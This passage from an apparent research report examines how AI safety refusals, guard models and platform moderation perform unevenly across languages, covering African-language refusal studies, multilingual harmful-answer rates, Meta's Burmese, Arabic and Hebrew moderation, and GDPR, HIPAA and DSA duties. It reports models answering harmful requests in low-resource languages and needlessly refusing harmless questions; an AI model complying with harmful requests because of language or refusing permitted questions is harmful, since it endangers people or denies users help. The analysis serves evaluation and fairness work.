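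The researchers also calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani", and found an average of about 1%. This average covers only the African languages. The probability could be low in English too, because a fixed list of phrases misses many ways of refusing.

The worst languages on one measure are also not the worst on the other. Hausa retains almost none of the English signal, but its chance of a refusal phrase was 3.6%, about 16 times that of Swahili (0.2%). If the retained signal predicted refusals well, Swahili should have done better than Hausa. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that garbled output may have lowered the phrase scores. The models produced a lot of garbled output, especially in Amharic, where some answers contained corrupted script.

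Native speakers who read the answers found real safety failures. Mistral complied with a harmful request in correct, coherent Swahili, so poor fluency can't explain that failure. Llama was better at refusing in Swahili than in the other three languages, which fits its higher retained signal. AfriqueQwen often complied with harmful requests even in English.

Other research supports the general finding. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) introduces a benchmark of matched prompts in English and four West African languages, arguing that refusals that hold in English often fail in such languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes the same failure in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, and proposes a repair that forces the English refusal direction onto the model's internal state while it answers. If the repair restores refusals, that would show more convincingly than a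 correlation that the missing signal causes the failure. Researchers would also need to check that the repaired model still answers harmless questions.

### Why the studies disagree

The results probably conflict mostly because the studies tested different models. The Stanford study tested commercial models, and the African study tested small open ones. Oppong and colleagues note that developers don't specifically train open models of this size to be safe in African languages. Models also vary a great deal within one language. In Swahili, Llama retained 27% of the English signal while Mistral's was negative, and the government institutes' two models also differed widely.

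The choice of languages may matter too, but the two studies share only Swahili. In the African study, the only clear exception to the general failure was in Swahili. In the Stanford study, Swahili was among the worst languages for GPT models, but Grok was safer in Swahili than in English. Mustafa and Wu cite an earlier benchmark, S-Eval, where safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili. These results don't show how the commercial models would do in Twi, Hausa or Amharic, which the Stanford study didn't cover.

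The studies also measured different things. AfriqueQwen sometimes answered Twi prompts by copying them or adding Bible verses. Such answers aren't refusals, but they don't help anyone commit a crime either. A small model could therefore refuse almost no Twi prompts and still give fewer harmful answers in Twi than in English. This can't explain Grok's results, because Grok wrote explicit refusals in low-resource languages.

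The evidence from Africa is a good reason not to rely on a small open model's English safety training in these four languages, but it doesn't show that the large commercial models have the same weakness. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of model the same prompts in English, Swahili and Twi and having native speakers grade the answers.

### More harmful answers and more needless refusals

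Speakers of some languages may get both more harmful answers and more refusals of harmless questions. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that this is usual in low-resource languages. If they are right, developers can't fix the problem just by making the assistant more cautious, because that would also increase needless refusals, just as lowering a detector's threshold increases false alarms.

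For harmful answers, Lucas and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers 1% of the time in English, 28% in Kamba, 32% in Hausa, 34% in Javanese and 38% in Igbo. Newer models seem much safer. In the Stanford study, which used different prompts, GPT configurations gave harmful answers between 4.2% and 6.6% of the time across ten languages, including Javanese.

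The evidence on needless refusals is weaker. Lucas and colleagues describe a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 and gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets a helpful answer. At the start of the paper they attribute this to GPT-5, but the study they cite is from 2024, before GPT-5 existed. They also report that GPT-4 followed instructions about 20 percentage points less often in low-resource languages. That makes the assistant less useful but doesn't show that it refuses more often, because it can fail to follow an instruction without refusing it.

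In the government institutes' test, one grader observed that Model A often refused harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi and was more cautious there than in English, but no count is given. Researchers could get better evidence from MultiJail by comparing how often models refuse its 45 mostly harmless prompts in each language. That would also help to explain Grok's low rate of harmful answers in Bengali. If Grok simply refuses more of everything in Bengali, people who ask it ordinary questions in that language are also refused more often.

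Lucas and colleagues blame the way developers train assistants. During training, a program called a reward model scores possible answers, and the assistant learns to prefer those with higher scores. In low-resource languages, reward models picked the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Training on such scores can't teach an assistant which requests to refuse. Lucas and colleagues therefore want developers to build in safety earlier, while the language model is first learning from text. They also want communities to help define harm, and tests to report both kinds of error for each language.

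Their argument may underestimate how much an assistant can learn from training in other languages. English safety training is a likely source of Grok's refusals in Bengali and Javanese. But xAI, the company that makes Grok, may also have trained it on safety examples in those languages, so the refusals are only weak evidence of learning across languages.

### Anthropic's results in seven languages

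Some AI companies publish their own safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers both harmful answers and needless refusals. Anthropic tested the model in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It released a newer version of the model in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

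| How people use the model | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Through other companies' software, without added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| On the claude.ai website, with Anthropic's instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Anthropic combines the seven languages in these figures, but if each language has the same number of prompts, the figures still rule out a large problem in any one language on these prompts. Even if all the failures were in one language, the model on claude.ai would still answer 96.7% of harmful requests safely in that language (100 − 7 × 0.47) and refuse only 2.4% of harmless ones.

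The limit is much looser without Anthropic's instructions. By the same calculation, one language's safe rate could be as low as 62.7%, though a gap that extreme is unlikely. The 0% rate of needless refusals is more informative, because it means the model refused no harmless test prompts in any of the seven languages.

Anthropic graded the answers strictly, and many that failed discouraged drug use but gave details meant to reduce its dangers. The tests also leave out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside the model, so customers may get fewer harmful answers and more blocked requests than the table suggests.

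These limits don't apply to Swahili, Bengali, Javanese or any other language that Anthropic didn't include. The company could publish separate rates for each of the seven languages it did include, without running any new tests.

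## Facebook's name checks, Burmese text and Arabic and Hebrew classifiers

Facebook's checks act on real accounts and posts, so their mistakes can harm people, unlike mistakes in a test. In three episodes, the checks worked worse for some groups than for others. These episodes involved Native American names, Burmese text, and posts in Arabic and Hebrew. Facebook's parent company, which also owns Instagram, changed its name to Meta in October 2021.

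### Native American names

Facebook required people to use the name they went by in real life, though not necessarily their legal name. According to Business Insider's *Facebook's 'real name' policy is inadvertently freezing Native Americans' accounts*, the rule was meant to stop people hiding behind pseudonyms or impersonating others. Oyeniyi reported in the online magazine Bustle that Facebook temporarily suspended the accounts of Shane Creepingbear, a college administrator, and his wife Jacqui on Columbus Day in 2014.

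Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer who had used Facebook since 2007, lost access to her account in early February 2015. *Native Americans Say Facebook Is Accusing Them of Using Fake Names* (Bogado, 2015) reports that she sent Facebook a photo ID, a library card and a piece of mail. She briefly regained access the next day, then Facebook locked her out again. It restored her account only after journalists heard about the case, according to Engadget's *Native Americans still battling Facebook over 'real name' policy* (2015). Lone Hill said the same thing had happened to other Native users, including a friend who had to change his name from Cherokee script.

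These suspensions probably started with reports from other users, not with a name detector. Engadget reports that Facebook didn't search through names itself and that complaints often came in bunches. In a second article, *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts* (2015), Bogado explained that any user could get an account suspended by reporting its name as fake. The Daily Wildcat, a student newspaper, noted that the mistakes often involved names that combine adjectives and nouns. "Lone Hill" looks like an English phrase to someone who doesn't know the naming system.

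Reviewing each complaint fairly doesn't correct for unfair reporting. Suppose reviewers wrongly suspend one in ten of the people with genuine names whom users report. If users report 1 in 100 people with names like Creepingbear and 1 in 10,000 other people, the first group is wrongly suspended 100 times as often. The news reports describe individual cases, so they don't show how large the real difference was.

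In October 2014, Facebook apologized to drag queens and other LGBT users whose accounts it had locked, and promised changes, according to Naked Security's *Facebook is telling Native Americans their names are fake*. After Lone Hill's suspension, the digital-rights group EFF pointed out that the problem continued. In October 2015, a coalition of NGOs asked for equal treatment in an open letter published by Global Voices (2015). That December, Facebook kept its basic rule on names but began testing a new process in the US, which required people who reported a name to give more information and let the reported user explain special circumstances.

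### One Burmese word in two encodings

Computers store text as numbers called code points. Nearly every country uses the Unicode standard, but in 2019 most phones in Myanmar still used Zawgyi, a font with its own encoding. LaGrow and Pruzan (2019) explain in Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* that the two encodings share a range of code points, so a computer can't tell from the code points alone which encoding the writer used.

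The word မြန်မာ, "Myanmar", shows the difference. It looks the same on a Unicode phone and a Zawgyi phone, but each stores it differently.

| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1019 (letter m) | 103B (r sign) |
| 2 | 103C (r sign) | 1019 (letter m) |
| 3 | 1014 (letter n) | 1014 (letter n) |
| 4 | 103A (mark that removes a vowel) | 1039 (mark that removes a vowel) |
| 5 | 1019 (letter m) | 1019 (letter m) |
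| 6 | 102C (long a) | 102C (long a) |

The r sign begins to the left of the m, so Zawgyi stores it first, while Unicode stores it after the letter it belongs to. The encodings also use different numbers for the same sign. In Unicode, 103B is a y sign and 1039 places the next letter under the previous one. A program built for Unicode therefore reads the Zawgyi version as a stray y sign, an m, and an n with another m beneath it.

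A hate-speech classifier trained on Unicode has the same difficulty. Only three of the six positions match, so an insult that is common in its training data may be stored in Zawgyi as a sequence that never appears there. Training the classifier on Zawgyi as well would help, but it would need examples of many stored versions of each word, because Zawgyi has several code points for some signs and lets people type some vowels before or after a consonant. LaGrow and Pruzan compare this to an alphabet in which CAT and CTA look the same.

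Facebook instead converted the text before classifying it:

1. A model learned from public Facebook posts how often each sequence of code points occurs in Zawgyi and in Unicode.
2. For each new text, the model estimates which encoding is more likely. A word that starts with 103B is probably Zawgyi, because in Unicode that sign should follow a letter.
3. If the text is Zawgyi, a converter changes it to Unicode, and the classifiers then read the result.

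Facebook added this step around 2018 using Google's free software, which replaced less accurate hand-written rules. According to Google's *Myanmar Tools*, such rules can mistake Unicode text in Shan and Mon, two minority languages of Myanmar, for Zawgyi. Converting that text would garble it, so a poor fix for Burmese could make filters worse for Shan and Mon speakers. The newer model still had trouble with very short messages because they contain few clues.

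In 2019, Facebook also began converting posts for readers whose phones used the other encoding. The app identified a phone's encoding by measuring the width of a test string, since code points that combine into one character in one encoding may appear as two in the other. Myanmar was preparing a national switch to Unicode that year (Global Voices, *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate*, 2019). Facebook has since turned off the conversion for readers, according to a petition update by Saw Aung Myin (2025). The update doesn't mention whether the classifiers still convert old Zawgyi posts.

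LaGrow and Pruzan give no figures for how much hate speech the classifiers missed because of Zawgyi. Facebook's failures in Myanmar also had causes that converting Burmese text correctly wouldn't have fixed. Internal documents show that the company failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, according to the Associated Press report *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021). Another version, published by WCPO, attributes the failure to a shortage of moderators who knew local languages and cultures. The documents describe a similar failure in India, where Facebook lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali.

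### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, violence broke out in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, asked for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to do the study, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

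BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that Meta's systems detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Another was US law on terrorist organizations. Meta's rules against praising such groups had no exception for Hamas as the government of Gaza, so Palestinians could break them while discussing local politics.

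In Hebrew, by contrast, Meta left up more content that broke its rules, mainly because it had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the violence. The evidence for this is weaker, because Meta had no specific measure of missed violations and BSR relied on interviews and internal materials. Meta also wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and left up some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis.

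The per-user comparison doesn't show that the Arabic classifier was less accurate. Suppose Meta removes 50 posts per 1,000 Arabic speakers and 10 per 1,000 Hebrew speakers, and a fifth of the removals in each language are mistakes. Arabic speakers then have five times as many posts wrongly removed per person, although the two systems are equally precise. BSR had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language, so it couldn't tell how much of the gap came from differences in rule-breaking and how much from differences in classifier accuracy.

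BSR had reasons to suspect lower accuracy in Palestinian Arabic. The dialect is less common than some others, and Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood it. Reviewers' decisions also became training data, so the classifier could learn their mistakes. According to an internal document cited in Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, algorithms for Arabic terrorist content were wrong 77% of the time. If that means 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, precision was 23%.

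Each wrongful removal added a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make the user's other posts less visible or the account harder to find. The strikes stayed unless the user appealed. BSR considered these effects especially serious for journalists and activists during a crisis.

In one of the best-known errors, a contractor's employee working from a new US Treasury list of terms that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade added #AlAqsa to Facebook's block list, which hid the hashtag from search results. People were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites. Facebook blamed its algorithms, according to the Associated Press, but BSR's account shows that a person made the mistake and nobody caught it.

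BSR found no intentional bias but several cases of unintentional bias. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but disagreed about intent, describing Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR's evidence fits neglect better, since missing Hebrew data and poor dialect routing could produce these results without anyone intending them. But a company that knows about such a gap and doesn't fix it is still responsible for the harm.

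### Meta's Hebrew classifier and dialect routing

Meta committed to carrying out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and said it would study six more. It launched a Hebrew classifier but warned that less widely spoken languages are harder to cover because classifiers need large amounts of text. Arabic has roughly 40 times as many speakers as Hebrew.

The table shows what happened next, based on Meta's response (2022), its updates from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and a letter to Meta from the office of US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024).

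| Date | Hebrew classifier | Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Launched | Meta is testing ways to identify dialects |
| September 2023 | Marked "complete" | Meta plans to identify dialects |
| October 2023 | Not in use for hostile speech on Instagram because it didn't work well enough | – |
| September 2024 | – | Routing to suitable reviewers still in development |
| November 2024 | – | Routing launched |

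Meta marked its Hebrew classifier complete, but the next month it admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram. In the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) found that some of Meta's tools still lacked enough Hebrew text to work effectively.

Meta also had difficulty checking its Hebrew decisions. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes documents showing that Meta regularly scored the accuracy of moderation in Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but considered this unfeasible for some Hebrew decisions. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers. In ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve civil society groups asked Meta to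 publish the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. Meta's final update in December 2025 contains none of these figures.

### Different thresholds for Palestinians

Meta normally hid a comment as hostile only if its classifier was at least 80% certain. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in the region and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. A comment that scored 30% would then be hidden if it came from the Palestinian territories but not if it came from Israel.

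Meta explained that more Palestinian comments broke its rules. This can justify lowering the threshold somewhat, because a classifier underestimates the risk where harmful comments are more common than in its training data. But the reduction was very large. If the scores are accurate probabilities elsewhere, a 25% score on a Palestinian comment would mean the same as an 80% score elsewhere only if the odds of harm were 12 times as high among Palestinian comments: (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 12. Meta may also have decided to accept more mistakes because missed threats were more dangerous during the war.

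The Oversight Board described the change differently in December 2023, saying Meta had lowered the thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. This doesn't rule out an even lower threshold for Palestinian comments. Meta hadn't restored the earlier thresholds by December 11, according to PBS.

The Board overturned Meta's removal of two videos, one of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and one of a hostage kidnapped from Israel. JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023) reports that the Board blamed the hospital video's removal on insufficient human oversight of automated moderation. Lien and Vishwanath report that the Board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 but decided only 53 cases.

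Warren's letter cites a Human Rights Watch investigation of October and November 2023 that documented more than 1,000 removals or restrictions of peaceful support for Palestinians. In over 300 cases, users couldn't appeal a restriction on their account because the appeal button was broken or disabled, or led nowhere. Because the investigation collected complaints, it shows widespread harm but not what share of Palestinian posts Meta wrongly removed.

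### Meta's newer AI systems

Meta has changed its approach twice since 2024. In January 2025, it moved from searching for hateful content towards relying on users' reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. This probably reduces classifiers' mistakes, but it also gives more influence to people who report others in bad faith, as happened with the name suspensions.

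Meta then began replacing its older tools and many human reviewers with more advanced AI. Meta (2026) says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and can learn regional slang. Meta planned to use AI for more than 90% of reviews of some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

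Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees complained in November that the company's moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

Both sides could be right. Suppose humans make mistakes equally often in every language. If the AI makes 50% more mistakes than humans in languages that account for 10% of decisions, and 20% fewer in the rest, the total still falls by 13% (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.50 = 0.87). Meta's reply gives no separate figures for Arabic or Hebrew, so it doesn't show whether the gap BSR found has closed.

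Meta also points out that it is the only company to have published an independent human-rights review of its work in Israel and Palestine. That is to its credit, and the review is partly why the public knows about the missing Hebrew classifier. But Meta, citing limited resources, has dropped BSR's proposal to track hate speech by targeted group, so outsiders still can't tell how well it protects Jews, Muslims or other groups.

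### From public posts to private chats

An assistant's filters can fail for some of the same reasons. A guard model trained on formal Arabic may misclassify a Palestinian user's message, and labels from people who don't understand the dialect would train it to give wrong answers. Old Burmese documents may still contain Zawgyi text, so a privacy filter that recognizes names only in Unicode could miss the names in them. Converting the text to Unicode first is a simple precaution. A company could also lower its blocking threshold for one country during a crisis, and users there would have more messages blocked without knowing why.

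The harms differ, though. Wrongly removing a post can keep its author from reaching thousands of readers, while wrongly blocking a chat message mainly denies one person an answer, and that person can often rephrase the question immediately. Strangers also can't report someone's name in a private chat, so the reporting campaigns against Native American users have no close equivalent there.

But because social media posts are public, users could discover mistakes by comparing what happened to similar posts in Arabic and Hebrew, and Human Rights Watch could collect examples. Someone whose chat message is blocked sees only their own case, and someone whose name a privacy filter leaves in a company's logs doesn't see the mistake at all. If users can't appeal to a human, the company may not hear about the mistake either. Finding these mistakes in assistants therefore depends more on companies testing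 each language and publishing the results.

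## What law and providers guarantee in each language

Users can't see most of the mistakes an assistant's filters make, so it matters whether anything requires companies to look for them. Privacy law in Europe and the United States protects a name whatever its origin, but it doesn't require a filter to find every group's names equally often. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation by language, but sets no minimum accuracy. The companies that supply filters promise very little.

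### Missed names under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about any identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology.

Filters tend to miss rare names more often than common ones, so the names left unmasked are often the ones that identify people best. Suppose a company masks the names in its support chats and publishes the chats as anonymous. Missing the name James in a chat about a late parcel may identify nobody, but if the filter misses a rare full name, a quick web search will probably lead to one person.

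A chat that still identifies a customer after filtering is personal data, even if the filter masked 99% of the names in the collection. The company then needs a legal basis for publishing the chat, and the customer keeps rights over it.

Most companies that mask names in their logs do so as a precaution and don't claim the logs are anonymous. Two other duties then apply. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start. Both articles let a company take cost and the state of the art into account, so a missed name doesn't automatically break either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in December 2023, in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a leak alone doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security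 was appropriate.

That burden of proof makes it risky for a company to rely on average recall. If its filter had an overall recall of 95% but was never tested in Arabic, the company would struggle to show that the filter suited its Arabic-speaking customers. But the GDPR doesn't mention recall or explicitly require a separate test for each group, so regulators and courts would have to decide case by case.

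### Two routes to de-identified health records

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health records, lets hospitals and insurers share de-identified records much more freely. Section 164.514 gives two ways to de-identify a record.

The first, known as Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of identifiers to remove, starting with names. It covers the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not the doctor. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Safe Harbor allows no error rate, so a note that still contains the patient's surname doesn't qualify, however good the filter is on average. Even the best of the nine detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested missed about one name in every five notes.

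The second, more flexible route requires a statistical expert to determine and document that the risk of someone identifying a patient is "very small". The rule sets no numerical limit for that risk, and one missed name doesn't necessarily make it too high.

An average can hide a group at much higher risk. Suppose a filter leaves a name in 0.2% of notes for 95% of a hospital's patients, and in 8% of notes for the other 5%. Overall, it leaves a name in 0.59% of notes (0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 8%). An expert who sees only that figure might call the risk very small, although the rate is 40 times as high for the second group as for the first. The rule refers to identifying "an individual", which is a good reason to check each group, but it doesn't explicitly require the expert to do so.

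Some hospitals replace names with realistic substitutes so that readers can't tell which names in the notes are real. This also protects some groups less than others. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients with one note each, 50 have Bengali names. The filter misses 20% of those names and 1% of the other 950. If 5% of the substitutes are Bengali, the notes contain 10 real Bengali names and about 49 substitutes, so a Bengali name has a 17% chance of being real. For any other name, the chance is 1%. If all the substitutes are English-style names, every Bengali name left in the notes is real.

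### Accuracy by language under the Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates online services, including social networks and search engines. Article 15(1)(e) requires all but the smallest firms to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c) requires very large online platforms to break these indicators down by "each official language of the Member States". These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission has formally designated them.

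A text of the Act from the Council of the European Union limits this duty to languages "for which automated means were used". Those words are missing from Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, and from the summary in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which contains the templates that companies must fill in. Without that limit, a platform with no Maltese classifier should still fill in the Maltese rows, and a zero for automated removals would show that it had none. A similar row for Hebrew would have shown in 2021 that Meta had no hostile-speech classifier in that language.

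Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that "accuracy" is too vague for this purpose. Its literal meaning is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is misleading when most posts are harmless. They also pointed out that the Act doesn't specify which data to test on or whose judgment counts as correct. The templates partly fix this by asking for accuracy, precision and recall, and an explanation of how the company calculated them.

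An invented example shows how much the choice of indicator matters. A platform has 100,000 posts each in German and Maltese, and 1,000 in each language are harmful. German speakers successfully appeal half of the wrongful removals in their language, and Maltese speakers successfully appeal a tenth.

| | German | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 900 | 200 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 100 |
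| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Precision | 90% | 67% |
| Recall | 90% | 20% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The accuracy figures are almost the same, although the Maltese classifier misses 80% of the harmful posts. A classifier that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. The appeal figures are even more misleading, because they make the Maltese classifier look like the better one. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that counting what an automated system did can't reveal its mistakes, so people have to judge the decisions.

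Recall is the most useful figure for someone who might be the target of harmful posts, but the European Commission asks for it "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this means the platform checks only the posts it removed. Recall would then be 100% by definition, because the 800 harmful Maltese posts that stayed up would not be counted. To measure recall properly, people would have to label a random sample of all posts. In this example, they would need to read about 40,000 Maltese posts to find 400 harmful ones.

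The templates set no minimum for any of these figures, but they count human moderators as skilled enough in a language only if they understand it at level B2 (roughly upper intermediate) or above. Companies should describe how accuracy varies across demographic groups "where possible", in a free-text field.

The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives the volume of moderation decisions, not their accuracy, as its example of what readers can now compare. According to *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), the EU's public database of moderation decisions lacks language-specific data, so outsiders also can't easily check a platform's language figures against it.

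### Languages and services the duty leaves out

The EU's 24 official languages don't include Arabic, Ukrainian or Russian, although millions of people in the EU speak them. Turkish is an official language of Cyprus, but the templates appear to leave it out, since their language codes run from bg (Bulgarian) to sv (Swedish) and Turkish is tr. A platform's totals still include moderation of Arabic posts, but mistakes in Arabic could be far more common than average without showing up in those totals. The GDPR is broader because it protects a Hausa speaker in Paris as much as a French speaker.

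The EU's Digital Services Act only partly covers AI assistants. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include reporting twice a year. It does not have to report accuracy by language, because Article 42(2) applies only to very large online platforms (VLOPs). The reporting templates mark the language rows "Only for VLOPs".

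Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation's extra duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the designation also covers ordinary chat, though they think OpenAI may have to include chat when assessing the risks of search.

The designation could still help people outside the company measure language gaps. OpenAI will have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, which include harm to fundamental rights. A researcher could argue that blocking far more harmless questions in Arabic than in English is such a risk, and ask for the error rates.

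Even a full breakdown by language would miss many of the failures that matter to an assistant's users. The DSA defines content moderation as dealing with illegal or rule-breaking material that users provide. A blocked message fits that definition, but a blocked answer fits it less well because the model wrote it, and a name left in a company's logs doesn't fit at all. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation and a free appeal when a platform removes their posts, and the platform can't decide the appeal by automation alone. These rights belong to users of hosting services and online platforms, so they may not help someone whose chat message disappears.

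### What providers promise

A list of supported languages shows where a company is willing to sell a filter, but not how well the filter works in each language. In the test by Tan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation filter accepted Tamil text but performed so badly on it that customers would have been better off being told clearly that Tamil was not supported, as with Amazon's filter. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

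The model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter warns about the filter's limits with unfamiliar names and languages, and lists relying on the default settings without testing them as a misuse. The filter's Apache 2.0 licence provides the software without a warranty.

These warnings are honest, but they leave the testing to the customer. A small firm with 50 Arabic-speaking clients lacks the text and staff to measure recall in Arabic, while OpenAI could do it once for everyone. If a client's name leaks, the firm has to show under the GDPR that its security was appropriate, which may be harder if it skipped tests that the supplier had told it in writing to run.

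For safety, the closest thing to a shared standard is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The brief covers tests of whether a model will help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends checking automatic graders in each language, and testing the model and the finished product separately to find out which one failed.

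Since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages fully, the Forum suggests three tiers:

1. High-priority languages get full testing. Companies choose them by number of speakers, likely attackers, and variety of scripts and language families.
2. Additional languages get basic testing.
3. Low-resource languages get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research.

The brief doesn't quantify that minimum or commit any member to it. It also doesn't cover privacy filters or everyday harms. Two months later, Anthropic's system card still reported a single figure for seven languages combined, although its tests covered a wider range of harms than the brief.

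### The case for a published minimum

A provider could make a stronger promise by listing a language as supported only if its filter reaches a minimum recall in that language, such as 0.95, for each of several groups of names. The provider would publish these recall figures and the rate of false alarms.

This would help regulators apply the existing law, since they can't easily decide whether a filter was "appropriate" for Arabic speakers if nobody has measured its recall in Arabic. Having suppliers do the testing would also be cheapest, because one supplier's test can serve thousands of customers.

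The most obvious objection to requiring tests in each language is cost. Testing 24 languages, with five groups of names in each and 1,000 names per group, takes 120,000 examples. MasakhaNER 2.0's annotators labelled 200 sentences an hour. At that speed, with one name per sentence and three people checking each sentence, the work would take 1,800 hours, or about a year for one person. Finding realistic text would take more time. A company like OpenAI or Amazon can easily afford this, but a volunteer project can't, so a rule should probably apply only to large suppliers.

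Tests of dangerous knowledge cost much more. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they require native speakers who are also experts in a field such as biology. Many languages may have very few such people.

Small samples are a more technical problem. Suppose a filter passes only if a filter with a true recall of 0.95 would have at most a 5% chance of doing at least as well. The table shows how many misses this rule allows and how often a good filter, with a true recall of 0.97, would pass, assuming each detection is independent.

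| Names tested | Misses allowed | Chance that the good filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% |
| 400 | 12 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% |

With 59 names per group, good filters would usually fail the test. Even with 1,000 names in each of 120 groups, a filter with a recall of 0.97 everywhere would fail in about seven groups by chance, so suppliers would need to be able to retest with new names. For languages with very little text, a published estimate with its margin of error makes more sense than a pass-or-fail result.

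Another objection to measuring gaps between groups is that a company may have to find out its users' ethnicity. This is a serious concern, and the GDPR gives data about ethnic origin special protection. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describes a system that measures gaps in LinkedIn's products without assigning a race to anyone.

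The system uses surnames and locations to estimate the probability that each member belongs to a group, then weights each member's result by that probability. If three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the product fails only the first, the group's estimated failure rate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 60%. With many members, errors in individual estimates matter less, though they can still bias the result. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the product's results. They exchange only encrypted data, decrypt only the totals and delete the individual records afterwards.

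The method relies on US census tables with six broad categories, so it wouldn't work for most of the world. But testing a name filter doesn't usually require it, because an audit can measure gaps by substituting names, without asking customers about their ethnicity. Avoiding ethnicity data is harder when measuring over-blocking, because researchers may need to know whose real messages a filter stopped.

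The last objection is that attackers can use a published weak result to choose a language. This risk is small for a privacy filter, since someone looking for unmasked names first needs access to the text. It is more serious for a guard model that misses most threats in one language, but an attacker can find such a weakness with a few dozen test messages, and researchers already publish similar figures. Withholding results mainly keeps them from customers, who are less likely to run their own tests.

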